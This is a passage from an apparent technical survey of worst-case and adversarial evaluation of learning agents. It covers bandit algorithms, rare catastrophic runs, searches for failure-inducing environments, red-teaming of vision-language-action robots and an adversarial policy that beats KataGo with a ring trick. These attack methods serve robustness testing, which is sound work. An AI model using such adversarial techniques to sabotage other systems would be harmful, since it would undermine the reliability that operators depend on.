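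A deterministic agent does very badly in the worst case, even with only two arms. An adversary who knows the agent can work out its first choice and write 0 for that arm and 1 for the other. The agent will then see a reward of 0, so the adversary can work out its second choice and do the same, and repeat this for every round in the table. The agent collects no reward, but the table contains $T$ rewards of 1 spread over two arms, so one arm has a total reward of at least $T/2$. The agent's regret is therefore at least $T/2$, or 5,000 in 10,000 rounds. With $K$ arms, the same construction gives a regret of at least $T(1-1/K)$.

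An agent that tosses a fair coin in every round also has an expected regret of $T/2$ if one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. A good agent has to learn which arm gives more reward and still be hard to predict.

### How EXP3 works

Auer and colleagues achieve this with an algorithm called EXP3. It gives every arm a weight of 1 at the start and then repeats four steps:

1. It computes a probability for each arm, $p_i=(1-\gamma)\,w_i/\sum_j w_j+\gamma/K$, where $w_i$ is the arm's weight and $\gamma$ is a small number.
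2. It draws an arm at random with these probabilities and plays it.
3. It divides the reward by the probability of the arm it played. The result is the estimated reward $\hat{x}_i$ for that arm, and the estimate for every other arm is 0.
4. It multiplies the weight of the arm it played by $\exp(\gamma\hat{x}_i/K)$.

The division corrects for the rounds in which an arm's reward is not observed. Suppose an arm's reward is 1 and EXP3 chooses that arm with probability 0.1. The estimate is then 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, which averages to the true reward of 1. The term $\gamma/K$ guarantees every arm a minimum probability of being chosen. Without it, EXP3 might stop choosing an arm after a few low rewards and miss larger rewards later.

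For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the recommended $\gamma$ is about 0.009. If the first arm drawn gives a reward of 1, its estimated reward is 2, and the probability of drawing it again rises from 50% to only about 50.2%. Any single reward changes behavior only slightly, so an adversary gains little by planting misleading ones. Even an arm with a poor record has at least a 0.45% chance of being drawn each round.

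Auer and colleagues prove that EXP3's expected regret is at most

$$(e-1)\,\gamma T+\frac{K\ln K}{\gamma}$$

for any table. The first term grows with $\gamma$, since the agent explores more and reacts more strongly to noisy estimates. The second shrinks with $\gamma$, since the agent shifts sooner to the better arm. With $\gamma=0.009$ both terms are about 154 in this example. In general, the best choice of $\gamma$ gives a bound of about $2.63\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, which is roughly 310 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. Any deterministic agent has a regret of at least 5,000 for some table of the same size.

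No algorithm can do much better than EXP3 in the worst case. Auer and colleagues show that for every algorithm and every $T$, some set of arms causes an expected regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$. Even arms with fixed reward distributions can cause this much regret if their averages are close. Over 10,000 rounds, always playing an arm that is worse by 0.01 on average gives an expected regret of 100, but the difference is hard to detect before most of the rounds are over.

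### Low expected regret and disastrous runs

The bound of 310 applies to regret averaged over EXP3's random draws, so a single run can exceed it. Auer and colleagues describe a more complicated algorithm whose regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Algorithms for the classic problem, with fixed reward distributions, often lack such a guarantee because they explore so little.

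In the classic problem, expected regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that an algorithm that performs reasonably in every environment of the family cannot beat a certain multiple of $\log T$, which depends on how hard the arms are to tell apart. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) found that when algorithms reach this limit, the probability of a regret above $x$ is roughly $1/x$ for most continuous reward distributions, so a regret ten times as large is only about ten times as rare.

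The typical regret of such an algorithm over a million rounds is about 28 when there are two arms with normally distributed rewards, a standard deviation of 1 and averages that differ by 1. But in roughly one run in a million, the algorithm plays the worse arm for a large share of the rounds, and its regret reaches hundreds of thousands. The environment is the same in all these runs, so the difference comes from chance in the rewards and in any random choices the algorithm makes.

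Large regret usually starts with bad luck early in a run. The better arm gives low rewards in its first few plays, so the algorithm estimates that it is worse and rarely tries it again. On the order of $\log T$ unlucky rewards are enough, and the probability of such a streak falls only as a power of $T$. If the worse arm instead gives unusually high rewards at first, the algorithm keeps playing it, which soon corrects the estimate. Fan and Glynn confirmed this account by proving that in runs with large regret, the worse arms almost always show their usual averages.

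They propose more exploration as a remedy. If an algorithm of the type they study explores $1+b$ times as much, the probability of a regret above $x$ falls to about $x^{-(1+b)}$. Doubling exploration thus lowers the chance of a regret above 1,000 from the order of one in a thousand to the order of one in a million. More exploration also raises expected regret, which still grows only with $\log T$.

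More exploration also protects against misjudging the environment family. For example, an algorithm may be designed for rewards with a certain variance. Fan and Glynn show that if the best arm's rewards vary only slightly more than that, even expected regret, the average over runs, can grow as a power of $T$. If the assumed variance is far too low, expected regret can grow almost in proportion to $T$.

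*A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) proves that an algorithm cannot make large regrets exponentially rare if its expected regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$ in each fixed environment. The paper also gives an algorithm that makes them exponentially rare and has good worst-case performance.

*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) gives the exact trade-off between expected regret and the risk of very large regret. Suppose expected regret over $T$ rounds may grow like $T^\alpha$ in the worst environment and like $T^\beta$ in any fixed one, with $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1 and $\beta$ no larger than $\alpha$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the lowest achievable probability of losing a fixed share of all rounds is then $\exp(-T^\beta)$. For a million rounds and $\beta=1/4$, expected regret is of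 order 32 and the probability of such a loss is of order $10^{-14}$, compared with 14 and $10^{-6}$ for an algorithm tuned for the lowest expected regret. The missing constants could change these figures a great deal, but a moderate increase in expected regret evidently makes such a loss much less likely.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues show that, in a fixed environment, an agent that knows in advance how long it will run can make moderately large regrets as rare as the very largest ones. Without this knowledge, the agent will unavoidably have moderately large regrets more often.

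### One algorithm for stable and hostile environments

EXP3 is cautious even when nobody is working against it, so its guarantee in a stable environment is much worse than $\log T$. An operator who does not know whether the environment is stable would like a single algorithm that does well either way. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, provide one. It estimates each arm's total loss $\hat{L}_i$ in the same way that EXP3 estimates rewards, and then plays arm $i$ with probability

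$$w_i=\frac{4}{\left(\eta\,(\hat{L}_i-x)\right)^2}.$$

Here $\eta$ is $2/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, and $x$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A rough calculation shows why this works in a stable environment. If an arm loses $\Delta$ more per round than the best arm, its total loss after $t$ rounds is larger by about $\Delta t$, and the formula gives it a probability of about $1/(\Delta^2t)$. Over $T$ rounds, these probabilities add up to about $\ln T/\Delta^2$ plays. Each play adds $\Delta$ to the regret, so the total is about $\ln T/\Delta$. Exploring much less would risk settling on the wrong arm, while much more exploration would add unnecessary regret.

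For two arms and ten million rounds, the proven bound on regret against an adversary is about 17,890. If the arms are stable and differ by 0.5, the bound is about 229. The algorithm does not need to know the length of the run or which kind of environment it is in.

Zimmert and Seldin also compared Tsallis-INF with other algorithms in simulations of up to ten million rounds, each repeated 100 times. In stable environments, Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence so far, had the lowest regret, and Tsallis-INF was close behind. They then made the average losses of all arms jump up and down together, while keeping the same arm best throughout. With a difference of 0.1 between the best arm and the others, for example, the best arm's average loss alternated between 0.9 and 0, and that of the others between 1 and 0.1. The regret of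 Thompson sampling and of UCB1, a standard deterministic algorithm, grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds, while Tsallis-INF was almost unaffected. Thompson sampling and UCB1 probably did badly because they treat old and new losses as comparable. An arm they tried mostly in a bad period looks worse than one they tried mostly in a good period, even if it is better in both.

Zimmert and Seldin cite a 2016 result by Peter Auer and Chao-Kai Chiang that no algorithm with the best possible expected regret in stable environments can also have either the best possible high-probability guarantee against an adversary or the lowest possible expected regret against an adaptive adversary. The result does not rule out Tsallis-INF's guarantee, which uses a weaker measure that compares the agent with the arm that is best in expectation, not the one that turns out best in each run. Since Tsallis-INF's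 regret in stable environments grows only with $\log T$, it probably also has the occasional run with very high regret. All these guarantees compare the agent with a single arm played throughout, and they do not cover environments such as the two locking doors, where an action changes what the agent can do later.

### Two uses of randomness

EXP3 chooses at random so that an adversary who knows the algorithm cannot know its next choice in advance. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, instead uses randomness to decide when to try an arm whose value is still uncertain. It starts with a probability distribution over each arm's possible average reward and updates it after every play. In each round it draws one value from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw.

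Suppose one arm has given a reward in 50 of 100 plays and another in 1 of 3. The second has a lower observed average but a much wider distribution. If every average reward was equally likely at the start, the second arm gets the higher draw a little under a third of the time. As evidence accumulates, both distributions narrow and the algorithm almost always chooses the same arm. This is desirable in a stable environment, but it makes the algorithm predictable to an opponent. EXP3 instead keeps every arm's probability of being chosen at or above $\gamma/K$.

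An agent can also explore uncertain options without randomness. KL-UCB, another algorithm that Fan and Glynn discuss, calculates how good each arm could plausibly be and plays the arm with the highest value. It reaches the same limit on expected regret as Thompson sampling. This fits the fact underlying Yao's principle that randomizing cannot improve the best average under a fixed prior. Randomness can make exploration simpler to compute, but the agent needs it to avoid a linear loss only when it faces an adversary.

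The same use of randomness appears in environments with many states. Q-learning keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow each action in each state. After each step it moves one estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed, and the learning rate determines how far. One variant, UCB-Q, encourages exploration by adding a bonus for rarely tried actions. Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Posterior Sampling via Learning Rate Randomization*, replaced the bonus with random learning rates. Their algorithm, RandQL, keeps several copies of the estimates, updates each copy with its own random rates, and acts on the highest estimate. The copies disagree most about rarely tried actions, so the highest estimate for such an action tends to be optimistic, and the agent tries it.

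Tiapkin and colleagues proved a regret bound for a version of RandQL that changes its behavior only at the end of increasingly long stages. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (Wang, Xu and Chi, 2026) introduces RandomizedQ, which removes this delay. It combines one set of estimates that adapts after every step with another that preserves some of the initial optimism. Wang and colleagues tested it on a 10-by-10 grid with a reward only in the corner opposite the start. The agent had 50 steps per attempt, and one move in five went in a random direction. They also tested it on a 25-by-25 grid with 200 steps per attempt and in corridors of 20 and 50 states. RandomizedQ had substantially lower total regret than UCB-Q and both versions of RandQL in every environment, but they ran each algorithm only four times.

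These results are evidence that random learning rates help an agent find a distant reward. They don't show that randomness protects against an opponent, since the reward stayed in the same corner and nobody chose the environment to exploit the agent's behavior. RandomizedQ always takes the action with the highest current estimate, so all of its randomness is in the learning. Wang and colleagues also prove a regret bound that holds in every environment with a given number of states and actions. It grows at the same rate as the bound for UCB-Q, which uses no randomness.

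## Tests that search for the environments where trained agents fail

The rarity bound applies to the agent with the best possible average performance, and training rarely produces that agent. Only tests can show how a particular trained agent behaves. Testing every environment is easy in a small family. An operator can run the agent many times in each of the 24 treasure grids and note the worst average. But a maze with 40 places where there may be a wall has about a trillion versions. Nobody can test them all, and a random sample will probably miss the rare bad ones. Researchers therefore search for bad environments, using the results of earlier tests to choose which environments to test next.

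### Simple mazes that defeat good navigators

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2018), Ruderman, Everett and colleagues searched for mazes where agents with human-level average performance would fail. The agents had to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze using only a first-person view, and a program generated a new maze each time. The search uncovered mazes in which these agents failed to find the goal at all.

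*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the method as derivative-free optimization, which needs the agent's scores but not access to its network. A typical search of this kind runs the agent in several mazes, then makes new mazes similar to the ones with the lowest average reward. Random sampling almost never produced a maze in which the agent usually failed, but the search found mazes where it failed nearly every time. Many of the walls in these mazes were irrelevant, since the agent kept failing after the researchers removed them.

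Because these mazes are simple, the agents' regret in them is large. But a search that minimizes return can also find environments that are hard for any agent. In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) trained a network to turn a short list of numbers into an environment, so that their search could adjust those numbers instead of placing every wall. In a game where four agents harvest resources, the search reduced their average reward from 0.61 to 0.05, largely by spreading out the resources, which grow back faster when they are close together. Ideal agents would also have harvested less in that environment, so it is unclear how much of the drop is regret. In a racing game, the agent consistently crashed on a track with many sharp, unexpected corners and scored 0.13, compared with 0.99 on a nearly rectangular track.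 This failure is easier to attribute to the agent, because a driver who knew the track could presumably have slowed down in time.

Ruderman and colleagues also found that mazes that caused one agent to fail caused others to fail, even some with a very different network architecture. An opponent can therefore search for such mazes using a similar agent, without access to the deployed one. Choosing at random among several trained agents may also offer little protection, since they tend to fail in the same mazes.

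Training on average return barely penalizes an agent for failing in mazes that the generator almost never produces, and the rarity bound allows very large regret in those mazes.

An agent's performance in any environment found by a search is an upper limit on its worst-case performance $J_{\text{worst}}$, because its worst environment is at least as bad. The search does not give a lower limit, since a longer search might find a worse environment. Results can also be misleading when a search runs the agent only a few times in each environment. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of runs everywhere, and a search tries it three times in each of 1,000 environments. On average, the agent will fail all three runs in one environment, which will then look like a certain failure. Testing that environment again with new seeds would reveal the mistake.

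### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

A search guided by scores works only if scores differ between good and bad environments. If an agent almost never fails, nearly all its tests have similar scores. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) solved this problem by using data from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often.

The tests used a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The environments varied in the shape of the car's track and the humanoid's starting pose. For every training run, a log recorded the environment $x$, the stage of training $\theta$ and whether the agent failed. If the agent made extra random moves to explore during training, $\theta$ also included how many. A network learned from this log to predict the probability of failure, $f(x,\theta)$.

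The method assumes that weaker and stronger versions of the agent fail in related ways. In the ideal case, the true probability of failure is a product $g(x)h(\theta)$, where $g$ describes how dangerous an environment is and $h$ how prone a version is to failure. An early version that fails once in 100 runs provides 1,000 times as many failures to learn from as a final version that fails once in 100,000. The network may estimate $h$ badly for the final version, but this does not affect the search, which depends only on how the environments rank by danger.

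The search draws a batch of environments from the prior, runs the agent in the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats with new batches until the agent fails. Drawing new batches prevents the search from getting stuck on an environment that the predictor wrongly rates as dangerous. If the predictor were perfect, always testing the most dangerous environment of all would be fastest.

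Uesato and colleagues compared this search with random testing and with a simpler method that reruns the environments where the agent failed during training, starting with the most recent. The table gives the expected number of runs until the first failure, as the median over five agents, with the range in parentheses.

| | Random testing | Repeating earlier failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
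| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | No failures found | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

In the median case, the predictor reduced the number of runs by a factor of 198 for the car and 3,100 for the humanoid. Including the time needed to train the predictor, the search was 27 times as fast for the car and 61 times as fast for the humanoid, where random testing would have taken about three days.

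Retesting an agent in the environments where it failed during training is easy but can miss all of its remaining failures. One humanoid agent had learned to handle every pose that made it fall in training, but it still fell from others. Fewer than 20 of the car's training tracks could also occur in the tests, and none of them caused a crash.

These results are about rare failures and provide little evidence about exploration. The humanoid only has to keep its balance from an unusual starting pose. It doesn't have to search for a hidden goal, which is the task the maze agents fail at.

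### From finding failures to counting them

The search selected environments where failure seemed likely, so finding a failure in 33 runs does not mean that the agent fails once in 33 runs of ordinary use. Uesato and colleagues show how to correct for this selection and estimate the failure rate under the prior.

Suppose that 99% of environments cause a failure once in a million runs and the other 1% once in a hundred. The overall rate is about one in 10,000, so 10,000 random runs give about one failure, which is too few for a good estimate. A tester can instead draw environment $x$ with a probability $q(x)$ that favors the dangerous ones, and count each failure with the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. With $C_t=1$ if run $t$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ runs is

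$$\hat{P}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\,C_t.$$

It is correct on average for any $q$ that leaves out no environment where the agent can fail. A good choice of $q$ makes it less noisy. The noise depends on the average squared weight of the failures, for which

$$\sum_x\frac{p(x)^2f(x)}{q(x)}\;\ge\;\left(\sum_x p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}\right)^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is the final agent's probability of failure in $x$. The two sides are equal when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, so this is the best choice. In the example, it puts about half of the runs in the dangerous 1% of environments. About 50 of 10,000 runs then fail, and each failure counts with a weight of about 0.02, which gives the correct rate of one in 10,000.

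For the car, this method needed 750 runs to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the method needed 15,000 runs and random testing needed 510,000. Uesato and colleagues also used the method to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the versions, so it could not rank those. The version chosen with the new method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing.

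If the predictor wrongly classifies some dangerous environments as safe, the tester will rarely try them, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They also note that a predictor trained on weaker versions of the agent tends to overestimate danger, which is the safer error. Even a good estimate is only an average over the prior, so an operator who faces an opponent can't rely on it.

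### A shifted bridge and a hostile room

A tester can also build a bad environment by hand. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) made a set of small grids that each illustrate one safety problem, and tested two learning algorithms of the time, Rainbow and A2C, on them. In one grid, the agent has to get past a lake of lava to reach a goal worth 50 points. It loses 1 point per step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. The agents trained for a million steps on one layout, and then the researchers moved the passage across the lava up or down by one cell.

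The average return in the changed grid was −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C, even though Leike and colleagues excluded the worst quarter of the training runs to reduce noise. Some agents ran into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out, for a return of −100. The agents received the whole grid as input at every step, so they didn't have to explore to find the lava. But they had trained on a single layout, where following a memorized route worked as well as using the input to avoid the lava.

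Training on more layouts helps only partly. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained grid-world agents on up to 1,000 environments. Even agents that were nearly optimal in all 1,000 did not reliably avoid catastrophes in new ones. Using several networks to represent uncertainty, and adding a classifier that recognizes dangerous actions, made catastrophes much rarer but did not eliminate them.

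In another of Leike and colleagues' grids, the agent enters a room with two boxes, one containing a reward. An opponent predicts the agent's choice from its past choices and puts the reward in the box the agent seems less likely to open. An agent that chooses by a fair coin toss finds the reward half the time.

Rainbow used its random exploratory moves to choose between the two boxes. It learns a value for each action and takes the action with the highest value, except when it makes a random move during training. In the foe's room, it learned to walk up against the wall and stay there until a random move carried it left or right, towards one of the boxes. This worked reasonably well while random moves were common, but by the end of training only 1% of moves were random. If these go in all four directions equally often, a sideways move has a 0.5% chance per step, and about 60% of runs would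 last the full 100 steps without one. A2C learns a probability for each action, so it could randomize directly. It came close to the best possible result in this room and in two others, one where a friend placed the reward and one where chance did.

Both agents learned to randomize because predictable choices reduced their reward. This behavior can be fragile when, as with Rainbow, the randomness comes from a training mechanism that the developers later turn down. The agents faced the foe throughout training, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether an agent would learn to randomize without such an opponent.

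### Searches from 2026

Early searches tested agents that were good for their time, but later ones have had to test stronger agents. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that searching by reward stops working when all successful runs score the same, as they do in a common test task where the agent balances a pole on a cart. Their method instead uses human knowledge of the task to start with conditions that should be difficult, such as a high initial speed.

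An agent can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one, as happened in the simple mazes, so testing only difficult conditions can miss failures. Lin and colleagues therefore also spread their tests out, placing each new one far from those before it. If a condition can range from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test uses a value near 1 and the one after that a value near 0.5. The method needed less than half as much testing as random selection to find a first failure. This is a far smaller reduction than Uesato and colleagues reported on other tasks, but the method needs no record of the agent's training.

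*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns from every step in the log how the environment responds and how the agent acts, whereas earlier predictors learned only which environments led to failure. It predicts several runs in a new environment and uses them to estimate how likely the agent is to fail, so that only the environments with the highest estimates need testing in the real simulator. With the same number of simulator tests, it found 29% more new failures than the best earlier method in a parking task, 22% more with a humanoid and 79% more in a driving task.

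Xu and colleagues also found that failures recorded in a training log can be out of date. They reran the final parking agent in 4,547 environments from its log. It succeeded in 71 where the log recorded a failure, which was more than half of the recorded failures, and failed in 20 where the log recorded a success. The failure rate fell from 2.6% in the log to 1.4% in the rerun. A predictor trained on old failures can still help find dangerous environments, but testers have to confirm each failure with the final agent before they count it.

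Searches now also cover robots whose networks turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) reports hundreds of altered environments in which such networks failed, although they were nearly perfect in the standard ones. Random alterations also produced hundreds of failures, so these weaknesses were not rare. A search that only maximized failures found about as many as one that also rewarded variety, but most of its failures occurred in close variants of a few environments. The number of failures a search finds can therefore be a poor measure of how many different weaknesses an agent has.

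### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures is only limited evidence that an agent is safe, because the search may have been too weak to find them. Kohli and colleagues describe image classifiers that seemed robust until stronger attacks reduced their accuracy to essentially zero.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs at the time. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played poorly by ordinary standards. It led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, whose danger KataGo misjudged, and then captured the ring. Human experts could learn the trick and use it themselves. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defenses, including repeated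 training against new attackers. Some of the defended programs withstood the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same ring. These results show that a program can be very strong on average and pass every known test, yet still have a weakness that ordinary games hardly ever expose. They are not evidence about exploration, since both players know the rules and see the whole board, and the opponent can respond to every move.

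Ruling out failures requires a proof that covers every environment in the family. For image classifiers, Kohli and colleagues describe a method that calculates limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. These limits can be too loose to confirm a property that the network has. An exploring agent is harder to verify because each action changes what it observes next, and a proof would have to follow these effects through the entire run.

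## The grid-world experiment in which an agent learned to explore at random

The treasure can be in only 24 positions, so training can take every environment into account. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a transformer on whichever position was worst for it, and it learned to vary its search route at random. Its input included a random seed, which it was never instructed to use. When they trained the same kind of transformer on average return, it ignored the seed and always searched along the same path.

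The grid is the last of three tasks in the paper. In one of the other tasks, a network memorizes a list, and in the other, it colors the points of a ring. Neither involves exploration, but both show more clearly than the grid does when a network starts to use its seed.

### An objective between average and worst case

The paper uses losses, where lower is better. Let $L(x,s)$ be the network's loss on input $x$ with seed $s$. For each of $n$ inputs, the average loss over $m$ seeds is

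$$\bar L_i=\frac{L(x_i,s_1)+\dots+L(x_i,s_m)}{m},$$

and training minimizes

$$\left(\frac{\bar L_1^{\,q}+\dots+\bar L_n^{\,q}}{n}\right)^{1/q}.$$

The second formula raises the averages to the power $q$, averages the results over inputs, and takes the $q$-th root to return to the original scale. With $q=1$ this is the ordinary average. Larger values of $q$ give more weight to the inputs with the highest loss, and at $q=\infty$ only the worst input counts. Because the average over seeds comes first, a network's low loss on an input with some seeds can offset its failures on that input with others.

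Suppose a network can handle only three quarters of all inputs, with a loss of 0 for a success and 1 for a failure. A deterministic network always fails on the same quarter. A randomized network can fail on a different quarter with each seed, so that its expected loss is 0.25 on every input. The objective then has these values:

| | $q=1$ | $q=2$ | $q=16$ | $q=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same quarter fails | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
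| A different quarter fails with each seed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two networks tie on the ordinary average, as Yao's principle allows, and the randomized one is better at every higher $q$.

This use of $q$ comes from Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*. They wanted a test of image classifiers that was stricter than using random alterations to the images and milder than using the worst possible one. They apply the power to the alterations of a single image, then take an ordinary average over images. An image that the classifier gets wrong under every alteration therefore has limited influence, however large $q$ is. Von Oswald and colleagues apply the power to the inputs themselves, so one bad input can dominate the result.

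The objective is hard to estimate from random samples when $q$ is large. Suppose one input in 1,000 has a loss of 1 and the others have a loss of 0.01. At $q=100$ the true objective is about 0.93. A random batch of 100 inputs misses the high-loss input about nine times in ten, and the estimate is then 0.01. Rice and colleagues solve this problem by gradually shifting their samples towards the damaging alterations. They draw an alteration $\delta$ with probability proportional to $\mu(\delta)\,\ell(\delta)^t$, where $\mu$ is its original probability and $\ell$ its loss, and raise $t$ in steps from 0 to $q$. Their estimate is the geometric mean of the losses they encounter along the way, and it was much more accurate than random sampling.

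Von Oswald and colleagues kept the simpler random sampling and acknowledged that it biases the objective. The bias probably does little harm in the recall task below, where a deterministic network fails on a sizable share of inputs, so almost any batch contains some of them. It would matter more in a family where bad environments are very rare. In the grid world, they could try every treasure position, so they did not need to sample environments.

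### Why several good strategies can beat the best one

In Proposition 1, von Oswald and colleagues prove that randomizing lowers the worst-case expected loss under certain conditions. Let $M$ be the lowest worst-case loss that the network can achieve with any deterministic strategy. Suppose that with one set of weights, the seeds $s_1,\dots,s_N$ produce strategies that all have worst-case loss $M$, and that no input is a worst case for all of them. Then some randomized network has a worst-case expected loss below $M$.

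The randomized network simply picks one of the $N$ seeds with equal probability. On any input $x$, each strategy has a loss of at most $M$. At least one has a loss below $M$, since otherwise $x$ would be a worst case for all of them. Therefore

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(x,s_i)<M\quad\text{for every }x.$$

If there are finitely many inputs, the largest of these averages is also below $M$, which completes the proof. With infinitely many inputs, the averages could get ever closer to $M$ without reaching it. This cannot happen under the proposition's assumptions that the inputs form a closed and bounded set and that the loss varies continuously. The average then reaches its maximum at some input, so the maximum is also below $M$.

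The printed proof contains a small error. It assumes for contradiction that the smallest average loss over all inputs equals $M$, but the "inf" in that assumption should be "max". The proposition is correct with this change.

The proposition does not establish how far below $M$ the randomized network gets, so the improvement could be tiny. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary. A strategy with a poor worst case can still improve a mixture, as an example from the grid will show.

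Randomizing cannot help if one deterministic strategy already handles every input perfectly, so each of the three tasks has an obstacle that rules out such a strategy. The network has too little memory in the recall task and too few layers in the coloring task, and a larger network would overcome both obstacles. In the grid task, the obstacle is that the agent does not know where the treasure is, which a larger network would not fix.

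### Remembering a list and coloring a ring

In the recall task, a transformer reads a list of up to 20 keys, each paired with a five-bit value, and must then give the value for one of the keys. Von Oswald and colleagues used a variant of the transformer with a fixed-size memory too small for the whole list. A network that always stores the first $M$ of $N$ values fails when asked for a later one, but a network that stores $M$ values at random can answer any question with probability $M/N$. The network receives its random seed, which is ten bits long, with every item on the list.

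At $q=1$, the network did not use its random seed. On a given input it was right with nearly every seed or wrong with nearly every seed, and it did no better than a network with a fixed seed. Its answers began to depend clearly on the seed at about $q=16$, and at $q=32$ it had some chance of success on every input. In the main experiment, with $q=100$ and 30 seeds per input, it did much better on hard inputs than a network trained on the same objective with a fixed seed.

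The threshold near 16 is surprising, because in the simple example above the objective favors randomizing at any $q$ above 1. The network can presumably get stuck in a deterministic strategy during training unless the objective strongly favors randomizing. In the coloring task, randomizing had a clear advantage once $q$ exceeded 3. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with the objective of Rice and colleagues, where $q$ is hard to choose because it has no clear relationship to how robust the resulting classifier is.

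The coloring task uses a ring of ten points, numbered from 1 to 10 in random order. The network must give each point one of three colors so that neighbors differ. In each of its two layers, a point can receive information only from its neighbors, which is too little to coordinate the whole ring. A fixed rule for turning numbers into colors can work for many orders, but an opponent can look for an order where the rule fails.

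The results resembled those for recall. At $q=1$, the network either colored a given ring correctly with every seed or failed with every seed. As $q$ increased, it began to fail on different rings with different seeds, and its performance on hard rings improved greatly.

Von Oswald and colleagues also tried adding randomness only at the output. The network with the fixed seed gives each point a probability for each color, and they drew the colors at random with these probabilities. This worked less well than a random seed at the input. One likely reason is that each point's color is drawn independently, so neighboring points can easily get the same color. A network that receives randomness as input can take it into account when it coordinates the colors of neighboring points.

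### Voting helps recall but makes an explorer predictable

A randomized network can also run several times on the same input with different seeds and return the most common answer. With majority voting, the networks succeeded on nearly every input in both recall and coloring.

Voting can work even if most individual answers are wrong, provided that the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Suppose the recall network has stored the requested value with probability 1/4, and otherwise guesses one of the 32 possible values at random. It is right about 27% of the time, but each wrong value comes up only about 2% of the time, so the correct value will win a large enough vote. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the probability of the correct answer and that of the most common wrong one, and let $K$ be the number of wrong answers. The vote is correct with probability at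 least $1-\delta$ if the number of seeds exceeds

$$\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{K}{\delta}.$$

In the example, $\Delta$ is 0.25 and $K$ is 31, so about 260 seeds are enough for 99% reliability.

Voting does not help a deterministic network, which gives the same answer every time. However, the comparison with a single deterministic run somewhat favors voting. The network stores a different part of the list with each seed, so 260 runs together have far more memory than one. An operator with enough computation for 260 runs could also consider a larger network that stores the entire list. For coloring, an even simpler method is to run the network with new seeds until it produces a valid coloring, since anyone can check whether a coloring is valid.

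An exploring agent would lose its protection if it chose each action by a vote across random seeds. Suppose that 55% of seeds make it move up first and 45% make it move right. If the agent takes this vote over many seeds, it will almost always move up. The same happens at every later step, so the agent follows nearly the same route in every run, and an opponent can hide the treasure where this route ends. Unlike the recall task, where seeds that have stored the requested value all give the one correct answer, the grid has no correct first move, and the agent is hard to exploit because different seeds lead to different moves.

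The voted route could also be a poor one. After the first move up, the vote would still include the seeds that had chosen to go right, whose own routes might have reached that position much later or from another direction. The winning moves might not form any seed's complete route. Von Oswald and colleagues report results for voting only in recall and coloring.

### Training the grid agent

The grid agent is a small two-layer transformer. The first item in its input is its seed, a vector of random numbers. At every step the agent calculates a probability for each of the four moves and always makes the most probable one. Two runs with the same seed and treasure position are therefore identical, and any variety in its routes must come from the seed.

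This was deliberate, because most reinforcement learning algorithms make the agent draw its moves at random during training, which would have added a second source of randomness. In principle, an agent with a perfect memory does not need a seed at the start. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player who forgets nothing can reproduce any random choice among complete plans by making a suitable random choice at each step. The A2C agent that Leike and colleagues tested against an opponent with two boxes randomized at each step. Von Oswald and colleagues leave open whether this or a seed at the start works better in practice.

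Always making the most probable move makes the agent harder to train. A small change to a weight usually leaves the most probable move the same, so the return stays the same too and does not show which changes are improvements. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary method, which keeps a mean and a spread for every weight. In each round, it draws 300 complete sets of weights, tests them all, shifts the means towards the sets that did well, and adjusts the spreads.

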